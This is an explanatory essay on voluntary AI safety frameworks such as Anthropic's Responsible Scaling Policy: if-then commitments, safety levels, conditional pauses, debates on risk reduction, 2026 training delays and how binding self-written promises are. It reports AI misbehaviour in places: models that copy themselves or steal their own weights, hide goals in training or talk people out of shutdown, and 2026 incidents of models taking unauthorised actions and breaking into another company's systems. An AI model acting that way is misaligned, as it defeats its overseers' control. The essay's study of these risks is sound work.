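# How voluntary AI safety frameworks are supposed to reduce catastrophic risk

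## What the frameworks promise and how they might reduce risk

A voluntary safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if it finds them. No law required such policies when the first companies wrote them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. "Scaling" means making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better methods. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals. "RSP" has since been used both for Anthropic's own document and for this type of policy in general.

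Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Two commitments to manage catastrophic risk may cover events of very different magnitude, because the term has no agreed threshold. In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) used it for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a lower bar. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than a billion dollars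 of property, when a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes its developer's control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

### The if-then commitment

Developers do not know in advance everything a new model will be able to do. In a text for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new car model might turn out to have a dangerous capability, such as a rocket boost. A carmaker could put the heaviest protections on every car model, and pay for them even where they are pointless, or it could wait until someone gets hurt before adding them. If-then commitments are meant to avoid both outcomes.

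Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if necessary the company will delay deployment or development until they are. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the promise applies. Safeguards are measures against misuse of the model, theft of its weights or harmful behaviour by the model itself.

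The founding document of the approach, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, works through the case of biological weapons. In 2023, someone with enough training in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon. METR worried that a future language model would provide that expertise to a would-be terrorist by explaining laboratory protocols in detail. A developer would therefore commit to testing its models for this ability. If it found a strong form of the ability, it would have to ensure that users, including its own staff, could not get the model's help with a weapon, whether because the model refuses, because the company monitors its use, or because access is limited. It would also need security good enough that no malicious actor could steal the weights and bypass these safeguards.

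The developer's response depends on which protection is missing. If it cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with that ability until its security has caught up. The second response is more drastic because it interrupts research as well as sales, but a stolen model can do damage even if it was never sold. A developer with both protections may carry on. METR did not want to forbid such models outright, because it expected the dangerous ability to arrive together with very useful ones, for instance in medical research.

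METR's second example was a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. The main protection is again security, because the model itself might try to steal its weights. For even more extreme abilities, such as automating AI research so that progress suddenly accelerates, METR thought that adequate safeguards might require scientific advances whose timing can't be predicted, and that a policy might commit the company to pause indefinitely.

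The frameworks depend on capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it, or its user, tried. Karnofsky's primer describes the ideal evaluation for weapons. Determined people without relevant expertise would try to make and release a weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, much more often, written questions on biology and chemistry. The written tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is therefore unlikely to be any use to a terrorist, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model would be. Testers must also make a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance, and a cautious company leaves a buffer by acting when a model seems close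 to the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is political, because people who disagree about when or whether dangerous models will arrive can sign the same one. Someone who expects such models next year anticipates heavy safeguards soon, while someone who never expects them anticipates little more than a round of tests. METR presented this broad appeal as a main reason for the approach.

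METR also listed five components of a good framework. Limits are the specific observations that would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe. Protections are the safeguards the company needs to contain the present level of risk. Evaluation covers the procedures for catching warning signs promptly. Response concerns whether the company is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot improve quickly enough. Accountability covers how the company ensures it carries out the policy, how others can verify and criticise this, and how to prevent rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

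### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic organised its if-then commitments into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. ASL-3 covered any model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that succeeded about half the time on a set of tasks related to replicating itself.

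Each level set requirements for training and storing a model (containment measures) and for letting anyone use it (deployment measures). At ASL-3, the containment measures required security that groups other than states would be unlikely to break, and that states could break only at significant expense. The deployment measures required, among other things, that experts had tried hard to get the model to help cause a catastrophe and failed. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to meet the requirements for their level.

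The biosafety analogy doesn't hold for the higher ASLs, which were for systems that nobody had built, whereas even the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist. Anthropic therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the definition before training any ASL-3 model.

In 2023 "ASL-3" could describe a model or a set of safeguards; from October 2024 it referred to safeguards only. Anthropic (2026) says it first used the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept the levels as labels for protections already in place. For future capabilities, it now describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

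METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with laws on such frameworks, so "voluntary" now describes the origin of the largest developers' policies better than their legal status. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define their own thresholds. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents.

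### From a promise to less risk

A theory of change is a causal chain from an action to a desired result, along with the assumptions each link depends on. Here the action is adopting a framework, and the desired result is a lower chance of catastrophe. Three questions about the steps between them are easy to confuse.

It is hard to tell whether a framework changes what a company does, because nobody observes what the company would have done without it. For example, a company that promises a filter to block questions about bioweapons, and then builds one, might have built it anyway for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

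The change may not reduce the risk from the company's own models. Attackers may find a way around the filter, the tests may miss the ability that matters, or work on the filter may have taken engineers away from a worse danger.

A framework that makes one company safer may not reduce the risk to the world. If three companies reach the same dangerous capability within a few months and only one guards it well, a terrorist can go to one of the others. METR recognized this problem in 2023 and described a worse version, in which frameworks slow cautious developers while incautious ones rush ahead. It suggested that companies include an exception for that case, on the condition that any company using the exception openly admits that its scaling is no longer safe.

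Anthropic has changed its position on whether other developers' models should affect how it judges the risk of its own. Its 2023 policy measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, on the stated grounds that a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. In the 2026 version, the company argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could end up less safe.

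A framework can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. A company might make its own models much safer but barely reduce the risk to the world. Or a framework might change nothing at the company that wrote it but still do good because a legislature used its contents in a law that applies to every company.

People involved in the frameworks have published three accounts of how they should help. METR published the first when the frameworks began. The other two are recollections from February 2026, one that Anthropic published with its rewritten policy and one by Karnofsky himself, who had joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting. The three accounts are not independent, because Karnofsky had also helped METR with the original proposal, and the later two come from people explaining why they were changing the policy.

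Both 2026 accounts use the term "forcing function" for a public target that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise postpone. Anthropic also uses "race to the top" to mean competition in which companies copy or exceed one another's safety practices.

| | METR, 2023 | Karnofsky, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halt development when tests reveal dangers that current safeguards cannot contain | A substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal | No separate mechanism, but safeguards become requirements for training and launch |
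| Work inside the company | Turn general caution into specific protections to build first | Forcing functions for safeguards | An internal forcing function |
| Knowledge of the risks | Base decisions on tests that people with opposed expectations can accept | Consensus and common knowledge about risks and remedies | Thresholds as occasions to gather evidence and call on others to act |
| Other companies | Several developers adopt policies, and outsiders compare and criticise them | Wide adoption of a safeguard makes it easier to require by law | A race to the top |
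| Governments | Practice for later standards, audits and regulation | A testbed for regulation | Voluntary standards inform laws, and governments help with safeguards beyond one company's reach |

The accounts differ most over pausing. METR's text made readiness to pause one of its five components, and Anthropic's first policy plainly committed the company to it. Karnofsky says that critics mistook a voluntary pause for the frameworks' purpose, and that his three goals (the forcing function, the testbed and the consensus) never needed ironclad promises. He says the forcing function works because a company will try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly tied to safety. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can be ready to pause without anyone expecting it to do so often, but they imply different tests of success. Delays are the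 evidence to look for if the point was to hold dangerous models back, whereas a framework meant to get safeguards built on time might have worked perfectly without delaying anything.

METR expected that "voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". It described RSPs as a first step that companies could take themselves, and did not intend them to replace regulation. It revised that passage a month after publication because readers had worried that it was offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause.

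Taken apart into separate causal chains, the three accounts yield seven routes by which a framework might reduce risk:

- A company holds back a model, from release or from further development, until its safeguards are ready.
- A public target moves safeguards up the company's own list of priorities, even if it never delays a model.
- Capability tests produce evidence that brings companies and governments to agree on how serious a danger is.
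- Published commitments let outsiders check a company against its word and compare it with its rivals.
- Other companies adopt the same safety practices, or better ones.
- Companies that would not slow down alone agree to do so on condition that their rivals do the same.
- Lawmakers take practices that companies have already tried and make them binding.

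## Holding a model back until its safeguards are ready

The most direct of the seven routes is for a company to withhold a dangerous model until it can handle it. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, while the company's filter catches only some requests for that kind of help. Under its framework, the company keeps the model off the market, its engineers improve the filter, and the launch goes ahead three months late. The world is then safer than if the company had launched on schedule, provided that four premises hold:

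1. The company's tests detect the danger before the model does serious harm.
2. The threshold is low enough, and the required safeguards are strong enough, for the danger in question.
3. The company really waits.
4. The company uses the wait to reduce the risk, and no rival cancels the benefit by releasing something similar in the meantime.

A framework can fail because of one weak part. For example, a company with excellent tests can still launch a dangerous model while complying with its own policy if it sets the threshold for requiring safeguards too high.

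Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Safety progress means being able to develop new capabilities safely, risk evaluation means tracking and forecasting the risk of doing so, and capability restraint means holding development back when safety demands it. An if-then commitment makes restraint depend on evaluation, so a company with poor tests will hold back at the wrong times, even if it is sincere.

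### Conditional pauses, moratoriums and stops

People use "pause" for at least three different things. A conditional pause begins only if a model crosses a threshold and ends when the safeguards are ready, so it may never happen. An immediate moratorium would begin now, regardless of test results, and its advocates usually want it to cover every company. A permanent stop has no condition for resuming.

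Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that people who wanted a moratorium should campaign for conditional pauses instead. Anyone who calls for a pause, he reasoned, presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies and governments to adopt that condition. Anyone without such a condition wants a stop rather than a pause. Hubinger sympathised with that position but thought it unrealistic, because a stop would make companies and governments give up value they already had. A threshold for future models requires them to give up only value they might have later, which they are much more willing to promise. This is also a reason for some doubt that they will keep the promise, since the loss will no longer be distant when they have to act on it.

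In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine the idea of RSPs, wrote that in an ideal world developers would pause immediately until they were better prepared, rather than only under set conditions. He thought a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce risk more than even very good frameworks, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. He was also unsure whether pausing large training runs in the West alone would help, because hardware would keep accumulating, allowing faster progress afterwards, and development might move to countries with laxer rules. He considered the risk in 2023 low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to greater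 danger.

The distinction also explains how Anthropic can delay a model while rejecting a pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did both in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. But he also said the company needed to slow down, and would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

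### Hubinger's success story

Hubinger also set out, step by step, how conditional pauses might avert a disaster, offering this as one possible success story, not a forecast. The story depends on the difference between capability evaluations and safety evaluations. He thought careful engineering could make capability evaluations reliable. Nobody knew how to do the same for safety evaluations, which test whether a model would try to do something harmful, such as talking people out of shutting it down.

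In the story, companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only after meeting specific targets for safety, alignment and security. Early on, they rely almost entirely on capability evaluations, because a model that is unable to seize control from humans does not have to be trustworthy. The companies openly admit in their frameworks that nobody yet knows what measurement would show a more powerful model to be safe. After seeing the frameworks in operation, governments turn them into binding regulation. Meanwhile, researchers come to understand the inner workings of models well enough to rule out, for instance, that a model behaves well in training only to hide other goals. Governments then require this kind of examination for any model that might be capable of a takeover. A company whose model fails cannot scale any further, so it moves people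 and money from scaling into interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

Under this plan, the threat of a pause therefore matters as much as the pause itself, because it is meant to redirect effort towards the missing science. Events have followed the plan only in part. Some US states have written frameworks into law. But Westover (2026), a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and argues for slowing it, wrote in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies have kept scaling anyway, and the rule that should have blocked them until they solved this problem was not in place.

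Critics had pointed to that gap at the start. Replying to Hubinger in 2023, Akash Wasil said a good framework would name its tests and the results that would make the company stop or let it resume. He found vague promises instead, and summed up Anthropic's plan for ASL-4 as asking people to trust that it would work something out later. Hubinger wanted the frameworks to mark explicitly where tests did not exist yet. Another commenter objected that Anthropic's policy didn't mention that a pause might have to last for years, which is an important omission if the missing science develops slowly.

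### How much risk could conditional pauses remove?

Christiano estimated that a very good framework, effectively implemented, might cut risk about tenfold. He reasoned that strong signs of dangerous capability would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. He thought there was a well over 90% chance that the ASL-3 trigger in Anthropic's first policy would come before an irreversible catastrophe.

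The forecaster Eli Lifland replied that the claim seemed "wild". In his view, the outcome depends largely on how hard alignment is. If ordinary effort is enough, a pause adds little, and if alignment is extremely hard, a few extra years won't solve it. A pause makes the difference only if alignment is of intermediate difficulty, and he doubted that it is. He forecast that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%.

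Christiano answered that a very good framework would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult, because the pause would end when developers met the safety conditions, not on a fixed date. He also questioned Lifland's assumption of ordinary effort, since effort would not be ordinary in a world that had halted a ten-trillion-dollar industry for years over safety. He thought the gap between low and high effort in such a world was about a thousandfold.

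Lifland moved somewhat toward Christiano's view. He raised his estimate of the risk reduction from about 1.15 times to about 1.25 times, and in March 2026 he added a note that he no longer agreed with his treaty forecast. But they still disagreed about the main question, which was how likely a thousandfold increase in effort would be to change the outcome. Lifland first put the chance at about 5% and later at about 20%, whereas Christiano firmly believed that so much effort and a pause of many years would cut the risk substantially.

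Christiano also clarified in the exchange that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, and that the tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting good evidence of danger before a catastrophe, given a very good implementation. The figure is therefore close to an estimate of the first premise alone, assuming the others hold. It is not an estimate of what a voluntary policy at one company would achieve. His main concern was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out effectively.

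How much a framework reduces risk also depends on the other premises. Suppose the four premises are independent and equally likely to hold, and that a framework averts all of the risk if they all hold and none otherwise. If each holds with probability *p*, the framework averts *p*⁴ of the risk on average. Cutting the risk tenfold means averting 90% of it, which requires *p* to be about 97%.

| Chance that each premise holds | Share of risk averted | Risk falls by a factor of |
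|---|---|---|
| 97.4% | 90% | 10 |
| 90% | 66% | 2.9 |
| 80% | 41% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 6% | 1.07 |

If detection works 90% of the time and the other three premises each hold 80% of the time, the framework averts about 46% of the risk, reducing it by a factor of about 1.9.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Treating each premise as all or nothing is too harsh, since a filter that stops half of all attempts still reduces risk. The premises are also probably not independent. If they always held or failed together, and each had an 80% chance of holding, the risk would fall by 80%, to a fifth of its original level. This might be roughly right if careful companies are careful about everything. But the dependence can also be negative, because a company with more to lose from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold is more tempted to conclude that it hasn't. Karnofsky (2026), in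 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's risk assessment came under "distortive pressures" of some kind as the company prepared for ASL-4.

### Where the thresholds come from

The second premise drew the most technical criticism. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, objected that RSPs lacked core components of ordinary risk management. In many industries, engineers start from the level of risk that a regulator or company will accept, say one fatal accident in so many million flights, and work back to what the design must achieve. Anthropic instead started from capabilities. Its policy specified test results that would require ASL-3 safeguards but did not derive them from a stated probability of catastrophe, so readers could not check whether the threshold was in the right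 place.

Campos compared the approach with ISO/IEC 31000, a general risk management standard, and concluded that companies would do better to build on established methods. He also suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling" if nobody could rule out a 1% risk of extinction from models at ASL-3. Several experts had given him the 1% figure in conversation, so it is weak evidence of the actual risk, but his point doesn't depend on it because the policy offered no other figure. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and also recommended that companies define verifiable risk thresholds.

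Christiano conceded part of this. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being responsible, and he was unsure about the name himself. It's harder to say whether anyone could do what Campos asks. Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from many years of flight records, but there's no comparable record for AI catastrophes. A company that published a probability might only be presenting a guess as an estimate. That is a fair defence of thresholds based on capabilities, but without reliable risk estimates, advocates have little reason to be confident that the thresholds are low enough.

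Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 shows that evidence of risk can remain unclear even after a company has acted on it. According to Karnofsky, the company turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it no longer had a convincing argument that the danger was small. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the range between the two a "grey zone" and thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade the world to act.

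This is one reason Karnofsky argues that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. A company that halted development inside the grey zone could not show others why they should do the same, and he expects most people would think it was crying wolf. He also saw no plausible way for Anthropic to reach the security its old policy implied for the next level within about two years, unless it paused, potentially for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do that alone, and the company removed the implied commitment in February 2026. But he allows that a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm.

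His argument is strongest against long pauses that depend on convincing other people. It is weaker against a delay of a few weeks to finish a filter or secure a data centre, because the delay reduces the risk from the company's own model even if nobody else delays.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic announced several delays of the shorter kind in Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026. Three of them are easy to confuse:

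| What Anthropic is delaying | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers are not yet good enough for more capable models |
| Use of a new model to improve future models | 14 days, as an experiment | To slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development |

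Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Misuse classifiers are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on pretraining, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on general release. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the 14-day wait. Amodei also said that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

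News reports confused delaying training with delaying release. Johnson applied the six weeks to the public release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause in release and then gave the details of the training delay. The two measures address different dangers. Postponing pretraining gives a developer more time to improve security before there are weights to steal. Withholding a finished model from the public limits misuse, but a thief could still take the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that the current models stayed on sale throughout.

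The delays to pretraining and release closely resemble what METR recommended in 2023 for a company with inadequate security or protection against misuse. But no published threshold appears to have required them. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic had recently decided to demand a higher standard for the next generation than it had at the time, and that no actual or suspected incident prompted the decision. In explaining the release delay, he refers to the standard that the company believes more capable models need. He does not cite a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy for either delay. When Anthropic rewrote that policy in February, PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* that the company no longer promised to stop training models that cross specific danger thresholds.

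The episode is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is willing to delay a model than that its framework causes delays. Years of working under the policy may have made such a decision easier, but the company might just as well have made the same decision without any policy.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead. Neither offered evidence. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports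 that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although other news may have contributed.

There is better evidence that Anthropic means to use the time. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that make models more capable, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said the company would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic cannot control whether rivals use those weeks to catch up.

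Two pauses earlier in the year bear on the first premise. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. No capability threshold gave warning in either case before a model misbehaved. Still, the misbehaviour was far short of a catastrophe, and both companies responded by pausing, which is roughly the pattern Christiano had hoped for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Nolan's report, welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable and verifiable ones across the industry instead of ad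 hoc decisions.

### What the delays do to the pace of AI

The AI Futures Project estimated how much the November measures would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can presumably use better methods than it would have in November and recover much of the lost time.

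In the project's model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than a one-off delay to training, provided that the company keeps it up, because the wait recurs with each new model and each model would otherwise have sped up work on the next. Lifland measures the effect on two milestones: an AI as good as the best human researchers in the field, which would fully automate AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development, the first milestone would arrive about 2 weeks later and the second about 4 weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that it applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027.

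In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, estimate that allowing at most 15% of computing power to be used for making models more capable would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. By comparison, the November measures barely slow AI development.

But the yardstick covers only part of the fourth premise. Anthropic said it was delaying pretraining to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of good security work could prevent a theft even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days. The project's numbers don't measure that benefit. They are also uncertain, as Lifland says, and depend on a model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has been able to check against a real case. But they do undermine any claim that delays of this size give the world much extra time to prepare.

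### The case against waiting for a threshold

Westover argues against using safety cases, which are arguments that a particular model will not cause harm or escape human control, to pace AI development. Under such a system, a company must convince outside auditors with a safety case before it deploys a model, and must halt development if it cannot. This is stricter than a purely voluntary framework, but his objections also apply to weaker versions, because any conditional pause begins only when a particular model looks dangerous.

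He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Similarly, an AI company might recognise the danger in time but need a year to secure its systems. Frameworks include a safety buffer below each threshold to allow for this delay, but the buffer helps only if the company has correctly estimated how long the safeguards will take.

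He also objects that holding back deployment doesn't remove the risk of theft, because a company's algorithms can be dangerous in the wrong hands even before the company has built a dangerous model. Frameworks with security requirements for training, such as Anthropic's original one, partly address this. But they focused mainly on protecting model weights, and a thief with the algorithms and enough computing power can train their own model.

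Westover also thinks a promise to stop later does little to persuade rivals or foreign governments, because the company gives up nothing today. A company that slows down now shows it is serious and leaves more time to negotiate. If a safety case can block deployment, companies also have a reason to keep models from the public and avoid tests in which the models might misbehave, so outsiders may learn less about what the models can do.

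Most of these problems would remain even if auditors could measure danger perfectly. Since they cannot, he expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements made under heavy commercial pressure, so that dangerous development continues with official approval. He also concedes that auditors might instead hold a safe model back for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

If risk assessment is too poor to tell safe models from dangerous ones, a conditional pause may come too late or last too long. Westover therefore prefers a slowdown that doesn't require judging individual models, such as a rule against using any model less than six months old for AI research. That rule would also delay harmless models, which if-then commitments were meant to avoid. Amodei considers limits on computing power acceptable, but according to Johnson he is more enthusiastic about training pauses tied to safeguards,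 because they give companies an incentive to build safer technology. A company can end such a pause early by doing the safety work, which it can't do with a fixed delay.

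## How binding a promise is when its author can rewrite it

A company's promise to hold back a dangerous model reduces risk only if the company keeps it. Under a voluntary framework, nobody outside the company can enforce that promise, and the company can change the rules it wrote.

A commitment is a statement that one will act in a certain way, made so that others can rely on it even if acting that way later becomes unwelcome. Frameworks also contain several weaker kinds of statement, often in much the same tone. Suppose a company is working on a better filter for questions about biological weapons:

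| Kind of statement | Example | What it means if the filter isn't ready | Who can release the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | We expect the filter to work by March | The company was wrong | Nobody needs to |
| Plan | We intend to finish the filter by March | The company was late or changed its mind | The company |
| Public goal | We aim to finish by March and will report whether we did | The company has to admit a failure | The company, in public |
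| Commitment | We will not launch until the filter works | If it launches anyway, it breaks its word | The people it made the promise to |
| Legal duty | The law forbids a launch without a working filter | If it launches anyway, it breaks the law | A legislature or court |

Normally, only the person who received a promise can waive it. If Anna promises to drive Ben to the airport, only Ben can release her. A voluntary framework has no obvious person in Ben's position, because the company makes its promise to the public at large. The public has no way of agreeing to a change, so in practice the company releases itself.

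Anthropic's current policy contains commitments, predictions and goals. The company commits to keeping protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its present ASL-3 safeguards. It expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry for those weapons, but says it can't guarantee this. It also has a list of public goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it says are not hard commitments.

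Even the plainest commitment in such a policy is ambiguous, because Anthropic has always reserved the right to revise the document. The company might be promising to install certain safeguards once it has a dangerous model, or only to follow whatever version of the policy is in force at that point. In the second case, it could amend the policy the day before to remove the safeguards and still keep its promise.

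### Why the promise gets harder to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner can foresee wanting to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. A promise to pause has this problem because the company gains goodwill and recruits as soon as it makes the promise, but bears the cost later, and that cost grows with its sales.

Suppose keeping the promise costs the company *c*, the added safety is worth *s* to it, and breaking the promise would lose it trust worth *r*. If the company weighs only these, it keeps the promise when *c* is less than *s* + *r*. For example, a company with sales of $200 million a year might promise to halt sales for three months if a model proves dangerous, which would cost it about $50 million. If *s* + *r* is $500 million, the promise is believable. If sales reach $20 billion a year three years later, the same halt costs $5 billion, and the promise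 is believable only if *s* + *r* has grown more than tenfold. The safety benefit may well have grown, since the model is more dangerous, but it's much harder to measure than lost sales.

A company that wants to get out of a promise can break it openly, rewrite it in advance, or decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold that triggers it. The last option is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because the tests are often ambiguous and the company runs many of them itself.

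But a company may also go back on a promise because it has learned something. It may find that the promised safeguard is useless, or that pausing alone would only let a more careless rival take the lead. In that case *s* is small or even negative, and keeping the promise would be a mistake. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has learned something or given in to temptation, since a company under commercial pressure will have plausible reasons either way, and its leaders may sincerely believe them.

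### What can hold a company to its word

Reputation holds a company to a promise when outsiders notice if it is broken and the company needs the good opinion of someone who cares. It works badly for changes that few people can follow, such as an amended footnote about security. A company may also decide that breaking a promise is worth the damage to its reputation. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters as the company's shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, so the protest was not a direct response to the rewritten policy. Still, the company went public on schedule despite opposition from a prominent part of the AI safety community.

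Internal friction makes a rule slow to change. Karnofsky says he began pushing for what became version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and describes the process as long and laborious. That much friction would stop a manager from quietly dropping a safeguard in the week before a launch, but not leaders who are prepared to spend a year on the change. It also delays good revisions.

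A formal approval requirement keeps executives from changing a policy on their own. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Directors can refuse a change that executives want for the sake of one launch, but they can also vote to release the company from its commitments. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no chance to object beforehand.

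Employees often know more than any outsider, and some would object loudly or resign. Anthropic lets them report violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These measures help when a company breaks its policy but do much less when it amends the policy, because nobody can report a violation of a clause that no longer exists. Employees who own shares also stand to lose money from a long pause.

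### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic's policy is the best test of how these forces work in practice, since it is the oldest framework and the company has published its revisions. The main changes, most of them taken from Anthropic's own list, were:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If-then commitments, with a pause if safeguards fell behind |
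| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three; a broader exception for when rivals neglect safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for weapons; separate thresholds for two degrees of automated AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied promise to pause alone; company plans separate from advice to the industry |
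| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer research threshold; an explicit statement that the company may still pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

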